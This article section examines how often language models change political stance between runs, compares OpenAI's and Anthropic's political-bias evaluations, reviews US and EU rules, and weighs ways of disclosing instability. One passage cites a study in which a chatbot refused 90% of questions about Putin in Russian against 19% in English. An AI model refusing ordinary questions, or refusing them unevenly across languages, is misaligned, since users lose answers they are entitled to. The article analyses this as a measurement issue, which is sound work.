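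Hall warns that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo, which a Stanford Graduate School of Business article calls a kind of slant. Deployers also have to decide which questions should get balanced answers. Few people would want one on whether women should have equal rights, and Hall advises companies to settle which values they consider non-negotiable. Another idea in the article is to offer separate models for different political views. Each model could then hold a stable, open position, but users who picked one they agreed with might rarely encounter opposing views.

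Declining to answer is stable only if the model declines for everyone. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh (2025) in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. A company that reported only the chatbot's stance would leave out this difference.

### Different uses need different answers

Some deployers can't choose neutrality, because their software has to reach a decision.

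| Use | What a flip does | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot asked for its opinion | Gives two users opposite impressions of an issue | Give both sides by default and measure how often the model still takes one |
| Voting adviser | Sends the same voter to different parties | Calculate the match with a fixed formula and show near-ties |
| Moderator or grader | Treats identical posts or essays differently | Write precise rules and send close cases to a person |
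| Simulated survey respondents | May reproduce real differences between people | Keep the variation and check it against real surveys |

A voting adviser doesn't need a language model to pick the party. The formula in traditional applications gives the same voter the same result every time, and anyone can inspect it. The model can still explain the questions and the parties' positions in plain language. If two parties are almost equally close to a voter, naming both is more honest than recommending one.

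The case for consistency is strongest in moderation. Suppose a platform's model removes a certain kind of political post in 70% of runs. Two people who publish the same text then have a 42% chance of being treated differently, and neither can learn a rule to follow. People can also gain by resubmitting, since someone who submits the post five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one copy through. A majority vote over several runs helps with clear cases but does little when the runs split almost evenly, so close cases need a better rule or a human decision. Consistency also matters when a model marks student essays on contested subjects, because a second marking could change the grade.

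Removing the variation would ruin the results of a simulated survey. If 60% of real people with a certain profile support a policy, greedy decoding would still make every simulated person with that profile give the same answer. Even the same simulated person should sometimes change sides, as real survey respondents do. The amount of variation should match that of real respondents, and adjusting the temperature until the answers look varied enough doesn't establish that it does.

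Leaving the instability alone is easiest to defend when a deployer has measured it, found that the model rarely changes its stance between runs, and knows that little depends on any one answer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

Both companies publish evaluations of political bias. Neither describes repeated runs of its political prompts or reports how much the answers vary between them.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
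|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, with 100 topics in five political slants each | 1,350 pairs with opposing perspectives, on 150 topics |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | A Claude model |
| Main score | Average bias from 0 to 1 | Percentage for even-handedness |
| Repeated runs | None mentioned | None mentioned for this test |

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes prompts that range from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to charged conservative wording. The grader checks for answers that dismiss the user's view, amplify it, express the model's own opinion, cover one side more than the other, or refuse without good reason. Two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Strongly charged liberal prompts had the largest effect on the answers.

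This test covers one form of prompt variance, since OpenAI's stated goal is that objectivity should not change with the slant of the prompt. It can't measure how often a model changes sides. A model that endorses a wealth tax in every run could get the same score as one that endorses it in half its runs and condemns it in the other half, because both are expressing opinions. An average of 0.1 could also come from a slight bias in every answer or a severe one in a tenth of them.

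OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. At 0.01%, 100,000 of every billion answers would show some sign of bias.

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness gives a model two requests from opposing political perspectives and compares the replies. Anthropic has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since February 2025, and the even-handedness scores have risen. In November 2025, it reported 94% for its latest model (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*). By April 2026, it reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported 98.3% without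 a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also notes that routine updates to the evaluation changed earlier models' results, so part of the rise may come from changes to the test.

With 1,350 pairs, the standard error of a score of 98.3% is about 0.35 percentage points if the pairs are independent, so the improvement over Mythos 5 is much too large to be chance. But that standard error applies to the average and doesn't measure whether a particular pair would get the same verdict again. If each pair either passes or fails, about 23 failed. The same 23 might fail every time, in which case a few topics always get uneven treatment. Or every pair might have a 1.7% chance of failing, in which case no topic is worse than another. These two problems need different fixes, and repeating the test would show which one is present.

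Anthropic already repeats other tests. The same document describes five attempts at each vulnerability in several hacking tests, and eight runs per model in a test of resistance to attackers, which the company chose for "tighter error bars and reproducibility". It gives error margins for its election-misuse scores, such as 99.67% ± 0.66%, but the text on political even-handedness has none.

Anthropic also came close to measuring the effect of wording in its April election tests. It wrote over 200 questions about the midterms in three variations each and checked whether Claude searched the web for current information. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time. With that average, anywhere from 76% to 92% of the questions could have triggered a search in all three variations. Publishing the share of questions with mixed results would have resolved this ambiguity.

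The scores also depend on the definition of fairness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the company's own grader, Claude, with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude failed it. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' even-handedness ratings. Opus 4.7 scored 95% on Anthropic's measure but at most 50.8% for even-handed framing in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company acknowledging that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

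Outsiders can fill some of the gap, because Anthropic has published its prompts. Ten runs of all 1,350 pairs would take 27,000 answers, less than half the number that Bućan and colleagues collected. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from a machine-run news site, describes a separate test in which two Claude 5.5 models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. That sample is too small, because a model that is even-handed on only 92% of pairs would still pass all 36 about one time in 20. The site also found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the 99% that Anthropic reported for its 5.5 models in October.

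Independent benchmarks are more likely to include consistency as a goal in itself. Full Fact makes it one of five criteria and defines it as giving materially the same answer over time and when people ask in different ways.

### What the rules require

No American or European rule sets a limit on how often a chatbot may change sides.

In the United States, the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) covers language models that federal agencies buy. These models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the visibility condition by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The Office of Management and Budget's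 December 2025 guidance requires agencies to obtain an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar document, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Neither the order nor the guidance requires vendors to run the same prompt more than once.

Because the ban concerns intention, random flips in a model's stance would probably not breach it. A developer that stopped the flips by instructing the model always to oppose a wealth tax would be more likely to breach the ban, at least if it kept the instruction hidden. The order therefore gives vendors a reason to choose balance over a fixed stance, but little reason to measure how often their models depart from that balance by chance.

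The European Union's AI Act requires consistency only of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, these must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their life. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. These duties do not yet apply. When they do, the developer of a voting-advice tool could argue that the tool is intended to inform voters, not to influence them, and a general chatbot with no electoral purpose would probably fall outside the category. It is also unclear what accuracy means for a contested question. A system could match voters to parties with consistent accuracy on average and still recommend different parties to the same voter on different runs.

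Other European duties apply more widely but are less specific. The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It doesn't require them to warn people that the system's answer might change. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections. Unstable voting advice inside such a service could count as such a risk, although the law doesn't name it.

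### Ways of disclosing the instability

A deployer could publish flip rates in the model's documentation. A useful entry would give the questions, settings and number of runs, and would count moves to "neither" separately. With invented figures, it might read, "On 200 contested questions with 20 runs each, two runs took opposite sides 4% of the time. On 12 questions the rate was above 20%." The second sentence matters because an average of 4% could include a few questions on which the model takes each side about half the time. Reporting a separate rate for paraphrases would distinguish the effect of wording from chance.

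Deployers would need to update the disclosed figures with each version. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives, a change that the average position did not show. Few ordinary users read such disclosures, so the benefit would come mostly through auditors, journalists and companies choosing a model.

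A notice in the chat window reaches users directly. A general warning that answers may vary is easy to add, but it doesn't distinguish questions the model always answers the same way from those on which its answers split evenly. Users would probably learn to ignore it. A notice that appears only on unstable questions would be more informative, but the deployer would have to identify those questions through testing in advance and recognise them when users reword them.

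Experiments on expressed uncertainty give some idea of how people would respond to disclosure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Medical questions have correct answers, so the result doesn't show what a warning would do for someone forming a political opinion.

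Showing several sampled answers side by side lets users see the variation. How often this works depends on how the model's answers split between the two sides. The table gives the chance that the displayed answers include both sides, assuming every answer takes a side.

| Support per run | Two answers | Three answers | Five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 41% |
| 70% | 42% | 63% | 83% |
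| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% |

If a deployer showed each user two answers, half of the users of an evenly split model would see the same side twice and might conclude that its stance was firm. Five answers would mostly prevent this, but few people would read five essays. The deployer could instead print a tally, such as "14 of 20 answers supported this policy", but users might mistake it for an opinion poll or for the probability that the policy is right.

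People seem able to use conflicting answers. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 participants one or more AI-written passages in reply to an information-seeking question. Inconsistent passages lowered participants' opinion of the AI's ability but improved their understanding of the information, and the benefit was greatest with two passages, not three. It is reasonable to think less of a model that contradicts itself, though a deployer might dislike that effect.

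For a user who wants to understand an issue, a single balanced answer offers much of the same benefit as multiple sampled answers, costs less, and always includes both sides. But sampled answers show which side the model takes when it takes one, which a balanced answer conceals. That information matters most to someone about to let the model make decisions, such as a platform choosing a moderator. Published flip rates would provide it without making every user read two answers to the same question.
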